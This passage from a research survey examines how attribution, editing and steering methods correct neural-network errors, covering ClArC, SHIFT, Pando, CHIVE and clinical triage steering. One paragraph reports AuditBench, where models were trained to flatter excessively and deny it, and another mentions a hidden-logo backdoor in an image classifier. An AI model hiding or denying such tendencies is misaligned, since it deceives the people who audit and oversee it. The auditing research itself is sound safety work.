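This happens in real networks. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) studied skin lesion classifiers that had learned to use light reflections, plasters and ink marks. The direction for reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may be medically relevant. They therefore proposed a reactive version, R-ClArC, which applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a class associated with the cue or when a small classifier detects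 the cue in the picture. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with a reflection added.

| Network and pictures | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Reactive, by predicted class | Reactive, by detected cue | Reactive, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18, reflection added | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
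| VGG-16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16, reflection added | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, reflection added | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 percentage points, and in two of the three networks it also lowered accuracy on pictures with the reflection. The reactive versions avoided most of these losses. Requiring both conditions largely preserved accuracy on clean pictures but corrected little in ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Using only the predicted class as the trigger worked better on pictures with the reflection.

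A correction that never acts would also leave accuracy on clean pictures unchanged. In an experiment with computer-generated birds, Bareeva and colleagues trained networks to give a particular answer whenever a green box was present. With both conditions, the correction left a VGG-16 network's accuracy unchanged at 98.8% on clean pictures, but also at 27.3% on pictures with the box. In ResNet-18, the same correction raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.6%.

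### A comparison with very few examples

An evaluation from April 2026 compared several of these methods with baselines that use no explanations. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, wanted conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the cue may be almost perfectly reliable. They used five tasks:

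- judging the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the cue;
- recognising smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue;
- recognising blond hair, with gender as the cue;
- finding cancer in tissue samples, with the colour tint of each hospital's images as the cue;
- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue.

The first four tasks came in two versions of 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and the other class was evenly split. Each rare combination of class and cue had eight training and two validation pictures. The follicle data kept their natural proportions.

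Four of the five methods need group labels, which record each picture's class and cue. The two baselines were deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, and Group DRO, which retrains the whole network with more weight on groups that have a high loss. The other two were P-ClArC, here with some retraining, and RR-ClArC, which retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to a change along $v$.

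The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the altered picture shows the newly predicted class. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

The table gives accuracy on new pictures, averaged over the four groups so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. The label-based methods used the true group labels.

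| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiles, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
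| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

Average accuracy over all nine rows rose from 64.7% to 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better.

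The evidence for attribution is weaker than this ranking suggests. CFKD relies on altered pictures, not on attribution. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. Most of the ClArC methods' lead came from the squares and the smiles. On the three medical rows, the four label-based methods averaged between 75.9% and 78.7%, and P-ClArC was slightly behind Group DRO. The researchers trained only one network for each row, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

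The baselines were at a disadvantage too. DFR works best with pictures that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training pictures, usually 32. The network often classified all 32 correctly, which left DFR almost nothing to learn from. With the follicles, DFR had 372 pictures and came second.

Without the true labels, the ClArC methods depend on SpRAy, which produced usable labels for only five of the nine rows. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. In one version of the cancer data, SpRAy grouped the pictures by a black bar that appeared in a few of them. In one version of the smile data, only six of the 30 pictures of unsmiling faces that it assigned to the rare group belonged there. On the three usable rows other than the squares, RR-ClArC averaged 74.5% with true labels and 67.2% with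 SpRAy's labels, barely better than the 66.4% without correction.

The ClArC methods' many settings, including which layer to correct, were also difficult to choose. The researchers chose them by accuracy on a validation set with only two pictures from each rare group, so a poor correction could get both right by luck. On the blond-hair data, this procedure sometimes picked a layer that did worse on the test set than other layers. The researchers also did not try P-ClArC with a direction for an irrelevant feature, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the right cue and how much from the retraining that followed.

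### Choosing which layer to rewrite

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* uses integrated gradients to choose which layer to edit. The gradients are integrated along the path from a picture with the cue to its cleaned copy, which attributes the change in output to the activations in each layer. By completeness, these attributions add up to the same total in every layer, so the total cannot show where to edit. The method therefore weights the attributions by the direction of the planned edit and picks the layer with the largest result.

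Like ROME, the edit treats the layer as a memory, which here turns an input $k$ into an output $Wk$. Let $k^*$ be the layer's input for the picture with the cue and $v^*$ its output for the cleaned copy. The method changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

and chooses the vector $\Lambda$ so that $k^*$ produces an output close to $v^*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's usual inputs. The added term is called rank-one because it is the product of two vectors. For any other input $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k$, which is small if $k$ has little in common with $k^*$. The method then chooses a layer again and repeats the edit, as long as overall accuracy stays within a set limit.

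To test whether attribution had chosen the best layer to edit, the researchers edited each candidate layer of 12 networks separately. Attribution had picked the best layer in nine of the networks, from between 8 and 16 candidates in each. This is much better than guessing, and much better than causal tracing did in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Unlike in those experiments, the score here takes the planned edit into account, as Datta and colleagues' score does, and a known change to the picture caused the fault. Both differences probably help.

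The choice of layer mattered less than the type of edit. In one test, a hidden logo made a network trained on CIFAR-10 give the attacker's answer 99.9% of the time. Using a single cleaned picture, fine-tuning the last convolutional layer reduced this rate to 73.1%, a rank-one edit of the last layer reduced it to 2.6%, and an edit of the layer selected using attribution reduced it to 1.3%. The choice of layer mattered more with a different logo on ImageNet, where the rate was 15.2% after the last-layer edit and 6.2% after the attribution-guided edit.

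The next table covers cues that mark a class correctly. Each cell gives accuracy on pictures of the affected class, first without the cue and then with it. Fine-tuning used ten cleaned pictures, while the edits used one cleaned picture for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ten for the skin lesions.

| Data | Uncorrected | Fine-tuned | Last layer edited | Layer chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
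| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% / 100.0% | 88.2% / 99.7% | 96.7% / 98.9% | 94.3% / 96.2% |
| ImageNet | 81.3% / 91.7% | 64.6% / 75.0% | 81.3% / 87.5% | 81.7% / 85.8% |
| Skin lesions | 61.5% / 87.5% | 62.0% / 83.0% | 60.0% / 64.5% | 61.0% / 62.5% |

Each time, the attribution-guided edit left the smallest gap in accuracy between pictures with and without the cue, so the networks had come to rely less on it. But the gap narrowed because accuracy fell on pictures with the cue, from 87.5% to 62.5% for the skin lesions. The networks became hardly any better at recognising pictures without the cue.

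On the Waterbirds bird pictures, editing the last layer using ten cleaned pictures raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 62.9% to 66.8%. Editing a layer chosen using attribution raised it to 69.2%. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.7%. The baseline, Group DRO, reached only 63.6% on the worst subgroup, but it may have been a weak version, since earlier studies reported large gains from Group DRO on these pictures. Shah and colleagues had tested their correction on the same pictures and gained 19 points in a different network.

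### Letting a person choose the features

All the label-based methods above need some pictures in which the cue doesn't match the class. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed a cue without any such examples. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession predicted the labels equally well, so the training data didn't show which one the classifier was supposed to use.

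Their method, SHIFT, gets this information from a person. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection, plus an error term. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. SHIFT has four steps.

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the influential ones.
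2. Show a person the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it makes more likely.
3. Set the features that the person considers irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data.

The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers judged 55 of its 67 influential features irrelevant, many because they related to gender. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

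| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy at predicting gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
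| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. It also beat the concept bottleneck, a method that classifies each text only by its similarity to a list of concepts. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these gave the same overall accuracy as removing the features chosen by human judgement, but lower accuracy in the worst group.

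The comparison with neurons is relevant to the older objection that almost any intervention might help. Removing 55 neurons worked much less well than removing features, even though the researchers had used the balanced labels to choose the neurons. However, the neurons may have been a much smaller part of what the classifier used. On a grammar task in the same model, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

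SHIFT has an advantage over Group DRO and DFR here, because neither can work when two of the four groups are empty. But a person who knows that gender is irrelevant could delete names and pronouns from the biographies before training, without inspecting the network. The main comparison does not include this alternative. Deleting words would be harder for a cue that nobody had thought of, where a list of features to inspect could be more useful.

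## Whether attribution adds to what questioning a network reveals

Deleting names and pronouns from a set of biographies requires only a correct guess about what the classifier relies on. Anyone who can run a network can test such a guess by changing the input and observing the output. Attribution therefore adds something only if it reveals what such tests would miss or takes less effort.

Studies of this question use "held-out accuracy" differently from the rest of this report. They leave the network unchanged and measure how often an investigator, usually another language model, correctly predicts the network's decisions on new inputs. A high score means that the investigator has a good account of what drives those decisions, but it does not show that a corrected network would give more right answers.

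### Models with planted rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) created 720 language models whose decision rules they knew exactly. Each model decides whether to buy a car, watch a film or flag a policy violation, based on ten fields such as brand, price and mileage. Five fields have two possible values and five are numeric. Each model's rule is a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A two-field rule might be to buy used cars only below $40,000 and new cars only above $60,000.

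The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models with validation accuracy above 95%. The prompt never contains the rule, so an investigator has to infer it. A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to give the true reasons ("yes, because logging = Off"). The rest learned to make the same kind of decisions but give reasons from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one.

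These three groups address what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. An investigator with an interpretability tool can usually question the model as well, and may credit the tool with something that questioning alone would have revealed. The researchers controlled how much the model's own explanations revealed.

Each investigator saw the model's decisions on ten random inputs and the output of at most one tool for those inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. For RelP, the researchers used the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" as the metric and added up the scores of the words in each field. Pando therefore tests attribution to parts of the input, not to neurons or attention heads. On one input to a model that bought only used cars, RelP gave the car's condition a score of 7.9, its price 6.8 and its year 4.8.

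Each model followed its rule on all 100 of its inputs, so the experiment shows how well investigators predict right answers but includes no errors to diagnose.

### How much a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let $D$ be the queries and the model's decisions, $V$ its explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of a perfect investigator with the information in brackets, then

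$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the queries, the explanation and the new input. The gain is never negative, because a perfect investigator can ignore a useless tool. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.01 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), the gain is at most 7 percentage points.

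The proof starts with a perfect investigator, which always picks the more probable decision. Its accuracy is therefore one half plus the average distance between the probability of "yes" and one half. A tool can raise this accuracy by at most the average amount it moves the probability, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of $I$. The actual gain can be much smaller. If the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to either 60% or 80%, the output is informative, but accuracy doesn't improve because the best guess is "yes" in both cases.

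Real investigators are imperfect, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. A tool might help GPT-5.1 by drawing attention to a pattern already present in the ten decisions.

### RelP against questions alone

The table gives the percentage of held-out decisions that each investigator predicted correctly, averaged over rules with one to four fields. The researchers obtained the model's explanation by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it write ten more tokens.

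| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanations learned | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
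| None, but a search over decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP raised accuracy by 4.7 points when the models had learned no explanations and by 3.7 points when the explanations were misleading. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked better than RelP. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each figure, but all the investigators studied the same models and inputs, so a paired comparison would give narrower intervals.

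The last row weakens the case for RelP. The tree search generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted any of the ten decisions, and let the rest vote on each new input. It used nothing from inside the model, yet came within 2.6 points of RelP when there were no explanations and within 0.2 when they were misleading. The search had an unfair advantage because the researchers had specified what kind of rule to look for, which nobody knows for a real network. Its result still shows that the ten decisions contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so some of RelP's gain may have come from compensating for GPT-5.1's weak reasoning. Giving RelP's scores to the tree search would help separate this effect from any information that RelP adds.

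RelP helped investigators find the right fields much more than it helped them recover the whole rule. For rules with four fields, 81% of the fields that investigators named with RelP were correct, and they named 46% of the fields in the rule. Without a tool, the figures were 50% and 28%. Accuracy on these rules rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, and copying the decision on the most similar of the ten queried inputs gave 59.0%. A tree with four fields has 16 end points, so ten queries leave at least six of them unseen. An investigator who learns that price matters still has to work out the threshold and what the model decides on the other side of it.

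To see whether a better investigator could get more from the same models, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, develop and try 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best variant combined RelP with the model's explanation, a program that proposed simple rules, and a more structured prompt. It was only one or two points more accurate than RelP alone, and none of the variants found a new source of information inside the model.

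### The number of queries

RelP's advantage was largest, at about 10 points, when investigators had only three queries and either no explanations or misleading ones. The lead was roughly half as large at ten queries and kept shrinking as the number of queries rose to 50.

In practice, people who can compute RelP scores have the network's weights and can query it as often as they like. The scores also require a backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ten queries with RelP take roughly as much computation as 30 without it. Zhong and colleagues compared investigators given equal numbers of queries rather than equal computation.

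Their investigators also could not choose the queries. A person testing whether colour mattered would change only the colour. The researchers used this approach to establish which fields each model used. They resampled each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the decision changed more than 1% of the time. With enough well-chosen queries, a black-box method can identify the relevant fields without any attribution. RelP's advantage in this experiment was that it needed far fewer queries.

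### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

The other tools show what an activation represents, which may have little to do with the decision. The logit lens applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to find which tokens score highest. A sparse autoencoder lists the features present in an activation, each with a short description. A model that doesn't use a car's brand in its decision still has to represent the brand, so "references to the BMW brand" may appear among the features for every BMW.

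Zhong and colleagues measured this problem in the 80 car-buying models that had learned no explanations. They used each tool to score every two-valued field, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from which field it was, which value it had, and whether the model's rule used it.

| Source of the scores | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
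| Ordinary gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The gradient measures how the decision responds to a field, so it is small for a field that the rule ignores, even if the model represents that field clearly. A further test on all ten fields compared each field's scores in models whose rule used the field with its scores in models whose rule did not. On average, the RelP score was higher in the models that used the field 90% of the time, and the ordinary gradient was higher 85% of the time. Scores from the sparse autoencoders and the logit lens were higher about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

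Sparse autoencoders may still contain the information despite these results. The researchers scored a field by counting the features whose descriptions mentioned it, but the descriptions of the features with the largest gradients almost never did. In one car-buying model, the top feature in the last layer was described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The descriptions may have been wrong for a fine-tuned model.

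This analysis did not include circuit tracing. Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation by linking features in a graph from the input to the decision, so the explanation about representation fits it less well. But the graphs were so large that the researchers had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read them, and this format may have contributed to the poor result as much as the method did.

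### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

One advantage of planted rules over natural behaviour is that an investigator cannot guess them from general knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how much guessing can distort such tests. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifiers were wrong half the time. On several datasets, a model that had seen only the class names predicted more than 70% of the outputs, so it must have matched at least 40% of the errors. Attributions added little. In the older benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023), none of four kinds of explanation, including integrated gradients, improved predictions on average. Both results may partly reflect how well the predictor could do without explanations.

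In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that occurred naturally, including many mistakes. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps.

1. Run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have another language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, rerun the model each time and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
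4. Have a separate judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function that returns a random number. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11 when called with the values 10 and 2, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 replies. The misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", evidently caused the mistake, which occurred in only one of 30 replies after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

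The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely each claim was to be true. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe them in ordinary sentences).

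None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, a predictor that saw only the conversation gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% to 81.2% with a tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them. The predictors did respond to the tools. The natural-language autoencoder changed the verdict on more than a tenth of the claims, mostly towards "this edit will have no effect", which lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

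Almost all of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but only 3 of 479 true claims had a description that stated the causal link between them. This resembles the problem in Pando, where most tools revealed what the model represented but not what affected its decision.

CHIVE did not test RelP or any other gradient attribution, so it leaves open whether the methods that worked on planted rules would work on natural mistakes. The researchers excluded activation patching and steering because an investigator who can intervene in the model can almost run the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. They also kept only behaviour that a clear change to the prompt could explain, which favours investigators who read prompts, but removing the quality filters did not change the result. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues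 conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence.

In a more open-ended test, investigators with black-box tools did best. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have a hidden tendency, such as excessive flattery, and to deny it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the tendency in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, mainly those trained on documents describing the tendency, but hardly at all with those trained on example conversations. The tools again did not include gradient attribution.

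Some of these tools produced useful evidence when the researchers evaluated them separately, but the investigator used them too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. A repair team could have the same difficulty using an accurate list of neurons.

### When looking inside is worth the cost

Some interpretability researchers think that their methods are the wrong choice for errors that are easy to see. If developers can reliably provoke an error and recognise it, they can collect examples and train the model to answer correctly. Ordinary training is very good at turning examples and grades into the desired behaviour, without anyone knowing how the model produces it. On this view, examining the model's internals is more likely to help when developers cannot obtain the right examples or cannot tell a good answer from a bad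 one. For instance, the right examples were missing from the set of biographies with only male professors and female nurses.

Wrong sums and mislabelled photographs are easy to provoke and recognise, so this argument applies to most of the corrections in the earlier sections. It also fits the results for NeuRecover and the method of Prakash and colleagues, where less selective training raised accuracy at least as much on average.

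Orgad and colleagues make the familiar case that interpretability allows targeted changes instead of costly retraining, but they also defend a broader role for it. They point to problems that persist as models grow, such as false statements and bias. Ordinary tests detect these failures but don't show what causes them, and even a partial explanation could rule out some remedies and suggest others.

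The case for targeted changes depends on break rates, and the evidence on those is mixed. NeuRecover had an advantage over retraining for single types of error, but Prakash and colleagues found no noticeable protection for other abilities. Orgad and colleagues themselves describe these fixes as "not yet fully practical".

CHIVE weakens the argument about explaining failures, because its agent explained the mistake about the random-number function using only edits to the prompt. An investigation like this cost about $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The explanation also suggests training the model on more functions with misleading parameter names as a remedy. It does not identify the neurons responsible, but developers need that information only if they have already decided to change particular neurons.

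Attribution requires relatively little computation. It is harder to get access to the weights, which companies often keep private, and the expertise to interpret the scores. Orgad and colleagues accept that developers will want decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research do not yet have this evidence. They think it is too early to give up, because the field is young and the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years.

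RelP's large lead at three queries suggests that attribution might be worth using when few cases are available. A hospital, for example, may have only a handful of confirmed mistakes by a diagnostic model, because a specialist has to review each one. Attribution could provide more information about each case than its label alone. But the hospital could also edit those cases and see which changes alter the diagnosis, and it would need new labels from the specialist only when an edit changes the correct answer. A useful experiment would give both methods the same few mistakes and the same amount of computation, and compare how well each predicts the next mistake.

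## Why a correction that works on known errors can fail on new inputs

If the hospital used its handful of confirmed mistakes to correct the model, the correction could fix all of them without making the model more accurate for new patients. The table lists ways this can happen, with a test for each. Earlier sections covered the last three: RESCUE's corrections lost much of their effect on reworded questions, some classifiers relied on misleading cues, and attribution scores can be unstable.

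| Why the correction looks better than it is | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Some errors come right on a second try | Rerun the unmodified model on the repair set | It fixes nearly as many errors |
| Almost any change would tip close calls | Make equally large changes to random components | Similar numbers of answers fixed and broken |
| It damages right answers | Rerun every test question, not only the failures | Break rate above $r(1-a)/a$ |
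| It favours one answer | Vary how often that answer is the right one | Gains where it is right, losses elsewhere |
| The model has memorised the test | Use questions written after its training data | The gain disappears |
| It repairs a different fault | Sort the failures by type and try the simplest remedy for the commonest type | The simple remedy does as well |
| It overrides one case | Test other cases with the same fault | Only the original case improves |
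| It depends on wording | Reword the questions but keep the correction | Most of the gain disappears |
| It removes a cue that new inputs lack | Test inputs with and without the cue | No gain without the cue |
| It relies on unstable scores | Score two halves of the repair set separately | Few components appear on both lists |

### Errors that correct themselves

Language models usually pick each token at random from the more probable ones, so a model that got a question wrong once may get it right the next time. A repair set contains only questions the model got wrong, so a rerun can raise the score but cannot lower it.

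Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first run it gets 400 right and 600 wrong. Researchers put the 600 failures in a repair set, apply a correction that changes nothing, and run the model on them again. It now gets 240 of the 600 right, an apparent repair rate of 40%. Rerunning the other 400 questions would show that accuracy hasn't improved, because the model would get 240 of those wrong, a break rate of 60%. The net gain is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

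More generally, if $p$ is the chance of a right answer to a question and $E$ is the average over all questions, the share of failures that an unchanged model fixes is

$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}.$$

The share of failures that a model gets right on a second run can never exceed its accuracy, and equals it only if all the questions are equally hard. For example, if a model gets half of 1,000 questions right 80% of the time and never solves the others, its accuracy is 40%, but it gets only 80 of its 600 failures, or 13%, right on a second run.

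A model can correctly answer a question it has failed many times, even without being changed. In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) selected 101 mathematics problems for which a small language model had not completed a correct answer in 36 attempts under various settings. They then gave the unmodified model another 32 attempts at each problem, and it solved 24 of the 101 at least once.

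Making the model always choose the most probable token removes the randomness, but almost any change to the network will still turn a few narrow failures into right answers and a few equally narrow right answers into failures. This is why a random control needs a break rate as well as a repair rate.

### Four methods and 400 patients

The triage study by Basu and colleagues shows how several of these problems can affect one experiment. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 patient descriptions, and 132 of those 200 contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians decided the right answers.

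The researchers tried four methods of correction:

- suppressing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts;
- forcing features from a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of caught hazards, in Qwen 2.5 7B;
- adding a vector at layer 22 of the same model, which they call activation patching;
- adding a vector at layer 23, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

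Both vectors point from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for caught ones, so the last two methods are almost the same. None of the four uses gradient attribution. The study therefore tests whether changing what a model represents can correct errors, but not whether a method like RelP would have found better components.

| Change | Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
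|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts suppressed | | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts suppressed | | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Autoencoder features | 1 and 2 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Vector at layer 22 | 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Vector at layer 22 | 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Vector at layer 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Vector at layer 23 | 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
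| Random vector | 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Random vector | 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the change to the autoencoder features. But the edit may not have reached the output, because an approximate reconstruction of a layer's activations would probably have changed at least one of the 144 hazard verdicts, and none changed.

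At strength 1, the two located vectors and the random vector each corrected exactly as many missed hazards as they caused Qwen to newly miss. Rerunning an unchanged model would, on average, also produce equal gains and losses. The researchers sampled Qwen's tokens at random when identifying the missed hazards, but always used the most probable token when testing the vectors. That change could explain many of the changed verdicts at this strength.

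The stronger vectors did better than expected by chance. At strength 5, the vector at layer 23 had a net gain of 10 hazards, while the random vector had a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10, where the located vector did best.

The located vectors had an advantage because they were computed from the same 144 hazards used to test them. Each activation contains 3,584 numbers, so the difference between averages over 65 and 79 cases also includes chance differences between those patients. The researchers avoided this problem when choosing concepts by leaving out each case being tested, and could have done the same for the vectors.

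### Gains for one answer

The hazard counts also leave out false alarms. If Qwen classified every case as a hazard, it would correct all 79 misses and keep all 65 detections, but its accuracy over the 400 cases would fall from 70% to 36%.

Basu and colleagues report Qwen's false alarms before the corrections (40 of 256 harmless cases) but not after them. The best vector caught a net 15 more hazards, which would raise accuracy from 70% to 74% if false alarms stayed the same. Fifteen new false alarms among the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had not flagged, or 7%, would cancel that gain in accuracy. A clinic might accept many more false alarms than that to catch 15 more emergencies, but it would need to know how many the correction adds.

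*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls this risk label bias. A correction that only makes one label more likely will behave unpredictably on inputs with a different mix of labels. The paper recommends testing the correction on tasks where the model is already at least 95% accurate, because a push towards one label can fix few errors there but introduce many new ones.

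Scoring can also create apparent gains. With the refined keyword search, Qwen had 39 misses instead of 79, so about half of the supposed errors probably came from unexpected wording, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider" instead of "your doctor". A vector that only changed Qwen's phrasing could have turned some of those supposed misses into detections, even if, as Basu and colleagues argue, the scoring affected replies with and without steering equally.

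The researchers conclude that Qwen's activations contained much more information about hazards than its answers reflected. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, gave a random hazard a higher score than a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. This may overstate the hazard information in the activations, since most hazards came from the physician's descriptions and most harmless cases from real messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would score 83%. If the probe relied partly on differences between the sources, a correction had less unused hazard information to draw on than the 98.2% suggests.

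Even when steering favours no label, its gains and losses can roughly cancel out. *ChainSearch* (2026) tested steering vectors associated with correct reasoning on 512 new problems in an artificial arithmetic task. The vectors improved some answers and worsened others, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Applying them at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

### Memorised answers

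A correction can raise a benchmark score by helping a model recall answers it saw during training. The gain may carry over to every other memorised question, including held-out ones, but not to new questions.
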